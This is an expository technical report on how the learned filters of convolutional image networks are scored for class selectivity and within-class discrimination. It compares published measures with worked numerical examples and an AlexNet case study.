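# Sorting the learned filters of convolutional networks by class selectivity and within-class discrimination

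## What a filter responds to, and two questions for sorting filters

A convolutional neural network learns from labelled examples to recognise what is in a picture. It passes the picture through a stack of layers, where filters do much of the processing. A filter is a small grid of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts so that the network classifies pictures correctly. Nobody decides beforehand what each filter should respond to. AlexNet, a network from 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer and 256 in its fifth, and many later networks have several thousand.

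Two questions help to sort filters. The first is whether a filter's response differs between labeled classes, such as dogs and cars. If it does, the filter has some class selectivity. The second is whether the response reliably separates subgroups within a single class, such as spaniels and huskies that are both labeled only "dog". If it does, the filter shows within-class discrimination. These subgroups are called subclasses, and the training labels need not include them.

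Answering yes or no to each question gives four cases. This grid is a convenient way to organize measures that researchers have published separately, most of them between 2014 and 2023, but no standard scheme combines the two questions.

### From image to feature map

A filter's weights form a small grid, the kernel. The network lays the kernel over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the input value underneath, and adds up the products. Then it moves the kernel along and repeats the sum. The sums, laid out in the same order as the patches, make up the feature map. For example, a 3×3 kernel might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Its sum is 3 over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, 0 over a patch of even brightness, and −3 over the mirror image of the first patch. This kernel therefore responds positively to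 vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right.

A colour image consists of three grids, one each for red, green and blue, and a deeper layer takes as input all the maps that the layer below produced. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) explains that a separate slice of the kernel slides over each input map, and the network adds the results, position by position, into one output map. So each filter produces one map, however many maps it takes as input.

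Most networks then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The value before this step is the pre-activation, and the value after it is the activation. It matters which one is measured, because a slightly negative response and a very negative one both become zero after the ReLU.

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes AlexNet's first-layer kernels as measuring 11×11 pixels and moving four pixels at a time. By the fifth layer, the network has shrunk a 227×227-pixel image to a 6×6 map. Each cell in that map depends on a large region of the original image, called its receptive field. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) reports that the receptive fields in VGG-M, a similar five-layer network,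 grow from 7×7 pixels in the first layer to 139×139 in the fifth. A first-layer filter can therefore respond to an edge or a patch of colour, while a fifth-layer filter covers enough of the image to respond to a dog's face.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, call a whole feature map a unit. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, call it a neuron, and others call it a channel. In this report, all three terms mean the same as filter, which is one learned kernel together with the map it produces.

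### From a map to one number

A 6×6 map holds 36 values, and most scores need one value per image. The usual ways of getting it are global average pooling and global max pooling. If $h(i,j)$ is the value in row $i$ and column $j$ of a map with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, then

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} h(i,j), \qquad r_{\text{max}} = \max_{i,j} h(i,j).$$

The mean and maximum of a filter's map can describe the same filter quite differently. Suppose one image produces a 36-cell map with a single cell at 36 and zeros elsewhere, and another image produces a map with 1 in every cell. Both maps have a mean of 1, but their maximums are 36 and 1. Conversely, a map with one cell at 9 and zeros elsewhere has the same maximum as a map full of 9s, but their means are 0.25 and 9.

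Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, interpret the maximum as a feature's peak strength and the mean as its amount. They suggest using the standard deviation alongside the mean to distinguish a few strong responses from many weak ones. In the example above, the standard deviation would be about 5.9 for the map with one bright cell and 0 for the even map. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) illustrates the difference between the mean and the maximum with a picture reduced to thin edges, where average pooling makes the edges fade away and max pooling strengthens them.

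Repeated objects are a problem for both the maximum and the mean. The maximum keeps only the strongest peak in a map. The mean includes every peak, but the empty cells around them lower the average, a problem that *Multi-resolution Outlier Pooling for Sorghum Classification* (2021) raises for images with several small objects of interest. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, instead treat every local peak as a separate detection, so a wheel filter could register several wheels in one photograph.

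The choice of pooling also affects what a network learns if the network is trained with it. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, argued that average pooling rewards a network for finding the whole extent of an object, since every weak cell lowers the mean, whereas max pooling rewards it for finding one distinctive part. They trained the GoogLeNet network both ways on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Classification error was almost the same (35.0% with average pooling, 35.6% with max pooling). When the network also had to draw a box around the object, the error was 56.4% with average pooling and 57.8% with max pooling, a small difference in the direction they predicted.

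In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) replaced each AlexNet map with a single number, its maximum, and trained simple linear classifiers on these maxima. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, mean average precision (a score that is higher when a classifier finds more of the right images with fewer false alarms) fell only from 65.6% to 62.5% for the fifth layer and rose by a few points for the third and fourth layers. For detection, where the system must also locate the object, it fell from 47.6% to 25.4%. One number per filter therefore summarizes the location of objects poorly but their presence reasonably well, which makes the simplification tolerable for studying class selectivity.

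Published scores still differ in how they pool each map. Morcos and colleagues averaged each map before computing their selectivity index, as did *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) and *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024). Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer took the maximum over pre-activations. For a filter that responds to fur, a close-up of a dog and a dog across a field may give similar maxima but very different means, so average pooling can add variation within the dog class that is due to the photographer's distance. *LINE* (2026), a method for attaching text descriptions to units, still begins by pooling each channel of a convolutional network to one number.

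### Responses or weights

Researchers can also sort kernels by their weights, without showing the network any images. *CNN Filter DB* (2022) catalogues trained 3×3 kernels by dataset and task, which lets researchers group them by shape. Its individual entries range from 1,920 kernels to more than six million. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (2020) measures the cosine between the weights of two whole filters, which is near 1 when they have the same pattern and near 0 when they have nothing in common. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, list both class selectivity and the L1 norm, the sum of a filter's absolute weights, among the attributes of a unit.

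Class selectivity and within-class discrimination are properties of a filter's responses to a set of labelled images, so the same filter can score differently on another dataset. The shape and size of a filter's weights are useful to know, but they don't show which classes it responds to. In the first layer the weights act on pixels, and a person can often see from the kernel that it picks out an edge. In deeper layers the weights act on other filters' maps. A kernel slice that looks like an edge detector there finds an edge in a map of, say, fur responses, and its shape alone doesn't show whether dogs or cars will activate the filter. The size of the weights doesn't show this either. If the bias is zero, doubling every weight in a filter doubles both its L1 norm and its response to every image, so the ratio of the dog response to the car response doesn't change.

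### One unit per object, or many

Agrawal and colleagues argued in 2014 that a filter isn't necessarily a cat filter just because the ten images that excite it most are all cats, since its response to all the other cats is still unknown. They had an old dispute from neuroscience in mind. Some neuroscientists had conjectured that the brain contains "grandmother cells", which respond only to one very specific thing, such as the face of one's grandmother. The rival view is that the brain uses a distributed code, in which the joint pattern of many cells, rather than any single cell, identifies the object.

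Agrawal and colleagues tested the conjecture by looking for grandmother filters. A grandmother filter for cats, for example, must respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else. Among the 256 filters in AlexNet's fifth layer, they found candidates for only a few of the 20 PASCAL classes, including bicycle, person, car and cat. They also counted how many filters a linear classifier needed to reach 90% of its full performance. The classifier needed 15 filters for persons and 100 for cows or sofas, with a median of 40 across the classes. These results favour a mostly distributed code, at least in that layer of AlexNet. Rafegas and colleagues later speculated that highly class-selective units belong to a one-unit-per-object code and the rest to a distributed one. Gale and colleagues, however, found no unit in AlexNet close to a true grandmother cell, even though some popular scores rated units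 as highly selective. It therefore matters what each score measures, and a sensible starting point is the whole distribution of a filter's responses.

### Splitting the variance

Show the network a large set of labelled images and record one filter's pooled response $r$ to each. Every class $c$ then has its own distribution of responses, with a mean $\mu_c$ and a variance $\sigma_c^2$. Write $p_c$ for the share of images that belong to class $c$, and $\mu=\sum_c p_c\mu_c$ for the overall mean. The total variance of the responses splits exactly into two parts:

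$$\sigma^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_c p_c(\mu_c-\mu)^2}_{\text{between-class}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_c p_c\,\sigma_c^2}_{\text{within-class}}$$

To see why, take an image in class $c$ with response $r$, and write the response's deviation from the overall mean as $(r-\mu_c)+(\mu_c-\mu)$. Squaring this gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the deviations $r-\mu_c$ sum to zero within each class.

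Between-class variance is zero when the filter gives every class the same average response, and it grows as the class means move apart. Within-class variance is the spread that remains once the label is known. If subclasses are available, the same step splits it again. With $q_s$ for the share of class $c$ that belongs to subclass $s$,

$$\sigma_c^2 \;=\; \sum_{s\in c} q_s(\mu_s-\mu_c)^2 \;+\; \sum_{s\in c} q_s\,\sigma_s^2 .$$

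The left-hand sum is variance between subclasses. The right-hand sum is what the subclasses leave unexplained, or noise for short.

Raw variances are hard to compare across filters. Bäuerle and colleagues point out that one unit may range from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10, and that the weights of the next layer can cancel the difference. Proportions of variance are safer to compare because rescaling a filter does not change them. Between-class variance divided by total variance gives the share of a filter's variation that the class label accounts for.

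### Four filters

A hypothetical dataset contains equal numbers of spaniels, huskies, sedans and trucks, labeled only "dog" or "car". The table gives the mean pre-activation of four invented filters for each subclass, and the noise variance within each subclass.

| Filter | Spaniel | Husky | Sedan | Truck | Noise variance | Between-class variance | Within-class variance | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
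| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1 | separates classes only |
| B | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | both |
| C | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 17 | separates members of a class only |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 17 | 0 | 17 | neither |

Filter B has a mean response of 5 for dogs and 1 for cars, so the overall mean is 3 and the between-class variance is ((5−3)² + (1−3)²)/2 = 4. Spaniels and huskies each lie 4 away from the dog mean, so before noise the variance is 16 within the dog class and 0 within the car class. These average to 8, and noise adds 1, giving a within-class variance of 9.

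C and D have the same figures in both variance columns but are very different filters. With C, a cut-off at 5 separates spaniels from huskies almost perfectly, because it lies four standard deviations from either mean. If the noise is bell-shaped, the cut-off would misplace about one image in 30,000. With D, if the responses to all four subclasses have the same distribution, no cut-off does better than guessing. High variance within a class is therefore compatible with within-class discrimination but does not establish it. For datasets without subclass labels, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer propose dividing the standard deviation within a class by the standard deviation over the whole dataset. C and D both score exactly 1 on this measure. Where subclass labels exist, the two researchers also use a subclass selectivity score, which compares the distance between means with the noise and would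 distinguish C from D.

Suppose half of the photographs in every subclass show grass, and D gives 9 on average with grass and 1 without it, again with a noise variance of 1. Its mean for each subclass is then 5 and its variance is 16 + 1 = 17, as in the table. D separates dogs on grass from dogs off it very well, and it falls in the "neither" case only because the subclasses are not divided by grass. A result of "neither" therefore always depends on which subgroups were checked.

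A filter can count as "both" just by detecting one subclass, as B does with spaniels. B's average response is higher for dogs than for cars because half of the dogs are spaniels, but it responds to a husky the same way it responds to a truck.

Real filters rarely produce exact zeros, and class means always differ a little in a finite sample, so assigning a filter to a case requires a cut-off. The class label accounts for 94% of A's variance and 31% of B's. B counts as class-selective if the cut-off is 25%, but at 50% it joins C among the filters that separate only members of a class, even though the network hasn't changed.

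## Scores for how well a filter separates classes

One measure of class selectivity is the share of variance in a filter's responses that the class label explains, but most researchers use others. Some compare the average response to one class with the average response to the rest. Others look only at the images that activate a filter most strongly, or count the errors the filter makes as a detector for a class. The same filter can score as almost perfectly selective on one measure and nearly useless on another.

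### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted their index from neuroscience. They average a filter's map for each image, then average over the images of each class, and pick out the class with the highest mean, $\mu_{\max}$. With $\mu_{-\max}$ for the mean response across all the other classes, the index is

$$\text{index} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}.$$

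It is 0 when every class has the same average and 1 when only one class activates the filter. For the four invented filters of the previous section, the dog and car means are 9 and 1 for A, 5 and 1 for B, and 5 and 5 for both C and D. The index is therefore 8/10 = 0.80 for A, 4/6 = 0.67 for B, and 0 for C and D. (Those means are pre-activations. Taking them after the ReLU would lower the first two values slightly, to 0.79 and 0.65 with bell-shaped noise.)

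The formula uses only class averages, so C and D get the same score even though only C distinguishes spaniels from huskies. B's score is also close to A's, even though B does not respond to huskies.

With many classes, the index can also be close to 1 when a filter responds strongly to more than one class. If a filter responds equally to two classes out of 1,000 and not at all to the rest, the second class adds only 1/999 of that response to $\mu_{-\max}$, so the index is 0.998. If it responds equally to 100 classes, the index is still 0.82. A high baseline lowers the index. Adding 10 to every response of filter A doesn't change the gap between dogs and cars, but the index falls from 0.80 to 8/30 = 0.27. The index is guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 only if responses can't be negative. With means of 1 and −0.5, the formula gives 3.

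Morcos and colleagues acknowledged one of these limits, that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) repeats the caveat but defends the index as an intuitive way to pick out class-selective units. The index is also differentiable, so training can push it up or down. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) computes the index for the channels of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, at every epoch (a full pass through the training images).

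Other scores divide the difference between means by the spread of the responses. *TopoNets* (2025), a paper on networks with a brain-like spatial layout, uses the t-statistic

$$t=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_o}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2/N_c+\sigma_o^2/N_o}},$$

where $c$ is the target category, $o$ the other categories and $N$ the number of responses in each group. With 100 dogs and 100 cars, $t$ is about 57 for A and 9 for B, a much wider gap than 0.80 against 0.67, since the variance among dogs now counts against B. The drawback is that $t$ grows with the number of images. A hundred times as many photographs would multiply it by ten without any change in the filter, so a filter with a tiny preference will eventually pass any significance test. The measure d′ (d-prime) avoids this by dividing the difference by a typical standard deviation and leaving $N$ out. It is 8 for A and 1.3 for B, however many images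 there are.

### Mutual information with the label

Mutual information measures how much knowing a filter's response reduces uncertainty about the class. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, first sort each response into one of a few bins. If $T$ is the bin and $Y$ the class label, then

$$I(T;Y)=H(T)-H(T\mid Y),$$

where $H(T)=-\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the bin, and $H(T\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. The result is 0 when response and label are independent. With two bins it can't exceed 1 bit.

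With the boundary between the bins at 5, filter A carries almost exactly 1 bit about "dog or car", B carries 0.31 bits, and C and D carry none. With the boundary at 0, most cars fall in the same bin as the dogs, and A's information drops to 0.08 bits. Amjad and colleagues used 0 for networks with ReLUs, where it separates silent units from active ones, and found that extra bins made little difference to most of their results. Their networks were small and fully connected, with every unit receiving input from the whole previous layer, so this may not carry over to filters that are rarely silent.

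Unlike the index, mutual information doesn't depend on which class activates the filter most. With ten equally common classes, a filter that is active at a constant level for nine and silent for the tenth has an index of only 0.06, even though its silence identifies the tenth class perfectly. Its mutual information is 0.47 bits, the same as for a filter that is active only for the tenth class. The two measures can also move in opposite directions across a whole network. Morcos and colleagues found that networks with batch normalization, a step that rescales each filter's responses during training, had lower index values and higher mutual information than networks without it.

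Mutual information has its own blind spot when there are many classes. A filter that perfectly picks out one class among 1,000 carries just 0.011 bits, because it almost always gives the same uninformative answer, "some other class". A filter that is active for 500 of the classes and silent for the other 500 carries a full bit. Amjad and colleagues therefore proposed a companion score, Kullback-Leibler selectivity:

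$$\max_y\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(T\mid Y=y)\,\|\,P(T)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log_2\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

This score compares the filter's responses to one class with its responses to the whole dataset, and uses the class for which they differ most. The one-class filter gets $\log_2 1000\approx 10$ bits and the half-and-half filter gets 1 bit, which reverses their order. Both orders are valid, because the one-class filter gives a lot of information about one class while the half-and-half filter gives a little about all of them.

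### Scores based on the strongest responses

Rafegas and colleagues start from the $N=100$ images that activate a filter most. Each image gets a weight, its activation divided by the filter's maximum, and each class gets the share of the total weight that its images contribute. $M$ is then the smallest number of classes that together cover a chosen proportion, $th$, of the weight. The index is

$$\gamma=\frac{N-M}{N-1}.$$

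If one class covers the required proportion, $M=1$ and $\gamma=1$. If all 100 images come from different classes and all are needed, $\gamma=0$. A filter that needs 20 classes scores 0.81 and one that needs 40 scores 0.61, so the score is easy to convert into a number of classes, and the method also lists those classes. The score requires a dataset with many classes, because with only ten, $M$ can't exceed 10 and $\gamma$ can't fall below 0.91.

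The threshold $th$ keeps classes with negligible weight out of the count. In their experiments, Rafegas and colleagues set it to 1, which counts every class in the top 100 images. Suppose one filter's top images are 61 ladybirds and one image from each of 39 other classes, while another filter's are spread evenly over 40 classes. With $th$ at 1, both filters score 0.61. If the weights are about equal and $th$ is 0.6, the ladybird filter's score rises to 1 and the other's only to about 0.81.

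Precision, a simpler score, is the percentage of a filter's top images that belong to the same class. Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced it for filters in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015). They took the 60 images that activated each unit most, asked people what the patches responsible for the activation showed, and called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the patches showed the same kind of object. A "lamp detector" in AlexNet's fifth layer had a precision of 84%.

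Filters A and B both have a precision of 100% for dogs, since B's strongest responses all come from spaniels. C and D are both at about 50%, which is chance with two classes. Like the index, precision therefore doesn't distinguish C from D. It also doesn't distinguish A from B, because B's lack of response to huskies doesn't affect which images rank highest. Average precision, a related score that Agrawal and colleagues used in 2014, takes the whole ranking into account.

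*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) still uses a unit's top-activating images but replaces the human raters with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. The paper uses the model to judge whether the unit responds to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones. It also tests how much the number of images shown affects the judgement, and checks the method with a prediction task on held-out images. Replacing the human raters makes it possible to judge far more units, as well as features that have no class label. But the model is given only the images that activate the unit most strongly, so its judgement still doesn't take into account the images that don't activate the unit.

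### The share of total activation

Malakhova, in *Representation of categories in filters of deep neural networks*, proposed a score in 2018 that uses every image. She takes the maximum of the filter's map for each image and rescales these maxima so that the filter's weakest response becomes 0 and its strongest 1. The score for a category is its share of the total:

$$a_i=\frac{r_i-\min r}{\max r-\min r+\varepsilon},\qquad \text{selectivity}(c)=\frac{\sum_{i\in c}a_i}{\sum_i a_i+\varepsilon}.$$

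The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means all the activation came from the one category. With two equally large classes and a weakest response of zero, the share contains the same information as the index of Morcos and colleagues. Shares of 0.90 and 0.83 for A and B correspond to indices of 0.80 and 0.67, and C and D both get 0.50.

Malakhova tested whether a network trained without a "person" label could still have face filters. She ran 300 images of faces, cars, dogs and objects that look like faces through VGG16, a 16-layer network trained on ImageNet. She found face-selective filters, though fewer than dog-selective ones, which fits the large number of dog breeds among ImageNet's labels. Most of the face-related units were in the fully connected layers.

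These counts are hard to interpret because her cut-off was 0.01. By the formula, a filter with no preference among four equally large categories scores 0.25 for each, so nearly any active filter would pass the cut-off for nearly any category. The score also depends on class size, although Malakhova writes that the classes needn't be the same size. If 90 of 100 images show dogs and the rest show cars, a filter that responds equally to both scores about 0.9 for dogs. Dividing each category's total by its number of images would fix this.

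### The Gaussian confusion measure

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding convolutional neural networks via discriminant feature analysis*, treat a filter as a detector and estimate how often it would be wrong. For a class $c$, they calculate the mean $m_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$ of the filter's responses to that class, and the same figures, $m_o$ and $s_o$, for all other images. They assume that both sets of responses follow a bell curve and put the threshold halfway between the means. An image of the class below the threshold is a miss, and any other image above it is a false alarm. Adding the two rates gives

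$$Q(c)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m_c-m_o}{2s_c}\right)+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m_c-m_o}{2s_o}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The filter's candidate class is the one with the smallest $Q$. For dogs, $Q$ is 0.00006 for filter A, 0.34 for B, and 1 for C and D, which is what guessing would give.

The final measure, for filter $j$ in a layer, also rewards a strong response to the class:

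$$\mathrm{GCM}_j=\frac{Q_j/\overline{Q}}{m_j/\overline{m}}.$$

Here $m_j$ is the filter's mean response to its candidate class, and the bars denote averages over all filters in the layer. Unlike with the other scores, lower values mean higher selectivity. A filter with average error and average response strength has a score of 1.

Xu and colleagues applied the measure to the 256 filters in the fifth layer of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, after training it for object detection. They took the maximum of each map within a box around the object. One filter's nine strongest responses all came from dogs, and its two bell curves barely overlapped. For another class, they picked out three filters with low error, whose published scores are 0.05, 0.17 and 0.9. The last score is close to average, so either it is a misprint or it does not match the error rate it was meant to summarize.

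The denominator makes such a disagreement possible. Doubling all of a filter's responses leaves $Q$ unchanged but roughly halves the GCM, even though the next layer can cancel the doubling. The averages also make a filter's score depend on the other filters in its layer. The error $Q$ alone has neither problem, but it depends on how well the bell curves fit the responses. For filter B, the true error at the same threshold is about 0.51 rather than 0.34, because the dog responses form two separate humps and a single wide curve fits neither.

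Xu and colleagues use a second score, cluster purity, to measure precision for a group of filters. They record how strongly each filter in the group responds to each image, find the point where every filter is at its maximum, and report the fraction of the 200 images nearest that point that belong to the class. A car-tail filter had a purity of 0.54 alone, 0.86 with a window filter, and 0.90 with a car-front filter added.

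### Localist selectivity and recall

The strictest definition comes from research on grandmother cells. A unit is localist for a class if its responses to that class don't overlap with its responses to anything else. In practice, this means that every member of the class activates the unit more than any non-member does. The result is binary, and a single image can change it. Filter A would probably pass with a few hundred images per class and fail with a hundred thousand, because at least one dog image would then activate it less than some car image does.

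Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, turned the definition into a graded score. Their top-class selectivity is the percentage of a class's images that activate a unit more strongly than every image from the other classes. A localist unit scores 100%. The measure is also called recall at perfect precision, since it is the share of the class that a detector could find without false alarms.

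In their longer 2020 comparison, Gale and colleagues added two less strict measures from signal detection. Recall at 95% precision allows a few false alarms. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for random guessing. The error $Q$ of Xu and colleagues is 1 minus informedness, estimated from bell curves at a fixed threshold.

### Why scores disagree about one filter

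Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 100 images each, and one class is butterflies. A filter gives a response of 10 to ten of the butterfly images and 0 to the other 90, so its mean response to butterflies is 1. In each of the other nine classes, it gives 1 to two images and 0 to the rest, so its mean response is 0.02. The index is (1 − 0.02)/(1 + 0.02) = 0.96, even though the filter doesn't respond to 90% of the butterflies. The table compares this filter's scores with those of an ideal filter that gives 10 to every butterfly and 0 to everything else.

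| Score | This filter | Ideal filter |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.96 | 1 |
| Precision, top 10 images | 100% | 100% |
| Index of Rafegas and colleagues, $th=1$ | 0.91 | 1 |
| Malakhova's share of activation | 0.85 | 1 |
| Share of variance due to class | 9% | 100% |
| Recall at perfect precision | 10% | 100% |
| Best informedness | 0.10 | 1 |
| Mutual information, silent or active | 0.01 bits | 0.47 bits |
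| Kullback-Leibler selectivity | 0.08 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Localist | no | yes |

The first four scores are high because a strong response from this filter is good evidence of a butterfly, while the others are low because a butterfly is unlikely to produce a response. These two conditional probabilities can differ greatly when a filter rarely responds. The index belongs with the first four because it depends on the class mean, which is 1 whether 100 images each produce a response of 1 or 10 produce a response of 10 and the other 90 produce none.

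The Gaussian estimate falls in between because it underestimates the error, giving 0.44 when the true figure at the same threshold is 0.92 (90% misses plus 2% false alarms). The butterfly responses are nearly all 0 with a few 10s, but a bell curve with the same mean and variance puts more than half of them above the threshold.

Conversely, a perfectly localist unit can have a low index. In 2019, Gale and colleagues constructed one with an index of 0.06 that responds strongly to all ten classes of a toy dataset but slightly more strongly to every member of one class.

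### The comparison on AlexNet

To find out how much this matters in a trained network, Gale and colleagues ran about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet for the 2019 comparison and kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. They analysed 233 filters from the fifth convolutional layer (conv5), along with 2,738 and 2,239 units from the two fully connected layers that follow it (fc6 and fc7). To calculate precision, they used ImageNet's labels instead of Zhou's human raters, and the top 100 images instead of 60. They also calculated the index for each unit's second-best class.

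| Average over units | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class selectivity | below 0.25% | below 0.25% | below 0.25% |
| Precision, top 100 images | 9.6% | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Index, best class | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Index, second-best class | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Units in fc6 and fc7 score high for selectivity on the index, but their second-best class scores almost as well as the best, which wouldn't happen if each unit were devoted to one class. A unit that responded equally to 88 of the 1,000 classes and not at all to the rest would score 0.84. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top 100 images was the orangutan, with 14 images. Top-class selectivity was below 0.25%, which means that, for a class of average size, fewer than two images activated the unit more than every image from other classes did, and none of the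 hidden units was localist.

Gale and colleagues concluded that it was misleading to call the unit with the highest precision in fc6 a monarch butterfly detector. Monarchs made up 95 of its top 100 images and 59 of its top 60, far above Zhou's 75% cut-off, but those 95 images are only about 8% of the monarch photographs in the set. The unit's mean response to all the monarch photographs was 39.2, but its most common response was 0, which it gave to 72 clearly recognizable monarchs (5.8%).

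They also tested activation maximization, a popular way of labelling units by eye, which uses a second network to generate images that excite a unit as much as possible. The researchers showed 333 participants panels of 100 such images for each unit, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and what it was. In conv5, participants said yes in 21.7% of judgements, and only 4.3% of the filters, about 11, got a yes from at least 80% of participants. The figures were 21.0% and 3.1% for fc6, and 71.2% and 59.3% for fc8, the layer with one unit per class. Even where participants agreed on an object, it matched the class with the highest top-class selectivity in only 34% of cases in conv5 and 23% in fc6, against 95% in fc8. It matched the class with the highest index even less often, in no cases in conv5 and 19% in fc6. The images that most excite a unit can evidently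 show a recognizable object even when the unit is not selective for that object's class.

In their 2020 comparison, Gale and colleagues applied the signal-detection measures to these units and found that the most selective ones missed many members of their class, produced many false alarms, or both. They found the same weaknesses in units of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that other researchers had described as object detectors, including units for buses. They concluded that such networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers, and that signal-detection measures describe single units better than precision or the index.

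The measurements are convincing within their scope, and using only correctly classified images should, if anything, have made the units look more selective. But most of the AlexNet units, including the butterfly unit, came from fully connected layers, and the evidence about convolutional filters in that network comes from one layer.

### The case for milder definitions

Gale and colleagues conceded in 2019 that their strict measures went too far in the other direction. In fc8, the goldfinch unit had a top-class selectivity of only 8.4%, although nearly all goldfinches activated it more than most other images did. After the final step that turns the scores into probabilities, its selectivity was 95.2%, and a few goldfinches still scored lower than a few other images. AlexNet had classified all of these goldfinches correctly. A definition of "detector" that excludes units the network uses to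 classify images correctly is too strict for studying what its hidden filters contribute.

The strict measures give even lower scores when classes are rare. With 1,000 equally common classes, a unit that responds to every goldfinch and to only 1% of other images has an informedness of 0.99. But ten of every eleven images that activate it show something else, and its recall at perfect precision could be close to zero. The unit would still be very useful to the next layer, which can combine it with others to exclude the false positives.

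A filter with high precision and low recall can be useful too. When the monarch unit responds very strongly, the image almost certainly shows a monarch, and other units can detect the monarchs it misses. Zhou's definition describes such a unit fairly well, as long as "detector" doesn't mean that the unit finds every instance.

Narrow labels can also hide real selectivity. Participants who saw the generated images for one conv5 filter agreed on the label "dogs", while the filter's top ImageNet class was the flat-coated retriever. If a filter responds to dogs in general, its top images will be spread over more than a hundred breeds, and its precision for any one of them will be low. Zhou's raters could have answered "dog", so by substituting ImageNet labels, Gale made precision stricter than the measure they were criticizing, at least for filters with broad preferences.

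More recent evidence gives some support to the simple comparison of means. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four measures of face selectivity on a VGG-16 network trained to recognize both faces and objects. One was a ratio of mean responses, much like the index of Morcos and colleagues, with a cut-off where the response to faces was roughly twice the response to other things. The others were d′, a t-test and a rank test, which checks whether faces tend to rank above other images. For single cells of the feature maps, up to 20% were face-selective by the ratio and at most 3% by the other three measures. For whole filters, d′ gave the highest share, up to 35%. Averaging each map produced fewer selective filters than taking its maximum.

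Lado and Dobs also ranked the filters by how much silencing them harmed the network. The ratio came closest to that ranking, but the absolute correlation was only 0.29. They also trained a classifier to tell 100 people's faces apart using 96 filters chosen by each measure, and all four sets did about equally well. So although the choice of score greatly affected how many filters counted as face-selective, it had little effect on how useful the chosen filters were for identifying people.

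## Assigning filters to one class, several classes or none

Scores such as the class selectivity index are continuous, so calling a filter a "dog filter" requires a rule for turning scores into categories. A threshold selects every filter that scores above a fixed value, which may be none. A ranking selects the top few filters for each class, so it always selects some, even in an untrained network. Tagging labels a filter with every class that activates it often enough, and clustering groups the classes that produce similar responses in a filter. These rules can give very different counts of class-specific filters for the same network.

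Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues searched AlexNet's fifth layer for detectors of 105 kinds of object part, such as wheels and heads. They found detectors for 34 of the parts when they judged filters by average precision over the whole dataset. They then showed people each filter's ten strongest activations for each object class and accepted a part if at least seven of the ten showed it, which gave detectors for 59 parts. The second rule is easier to pass because it ignores weaker activations and most false alarms.

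### Tagging filters with class names

FilTag, a method from *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters* (2021), is meant for people who don't know how a network works. It runs labelled images through the network and tags each filter with the classes whose images frequently activate it. In an illustration by Nguyen, Hagenmayer and colleagues (2022), one filter is tagged dog, parrot and cat, another toucan and parrot, and a third only parrot. To explain how the network classified a new picture, the method lists the tags of the filters that the picture activates. The tags can also help explain errors on noisy images.

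Tagging needs two cut-offs, one for how strong a response must be to count as activation and one for how many images of a class must activate the filter to count as "frequently". The table shows the results of three combinations of these cut-offs for the four invented filters from the first section, with bell-shaped noise.

| Filter | Above 5 for over 60% of the class | Above 5 for over 40% of the class | Above 0 for over 60% of the class |
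|---|---|---|---|
| A (separates classes only) | dog | dog | dog, car |
| B (responds to spaniels) | none | dog | dog, car |
| C (separates members of a class only) | none | dog, car | dog, car |
| D (separates neither) | none | dog, car | dog, car |

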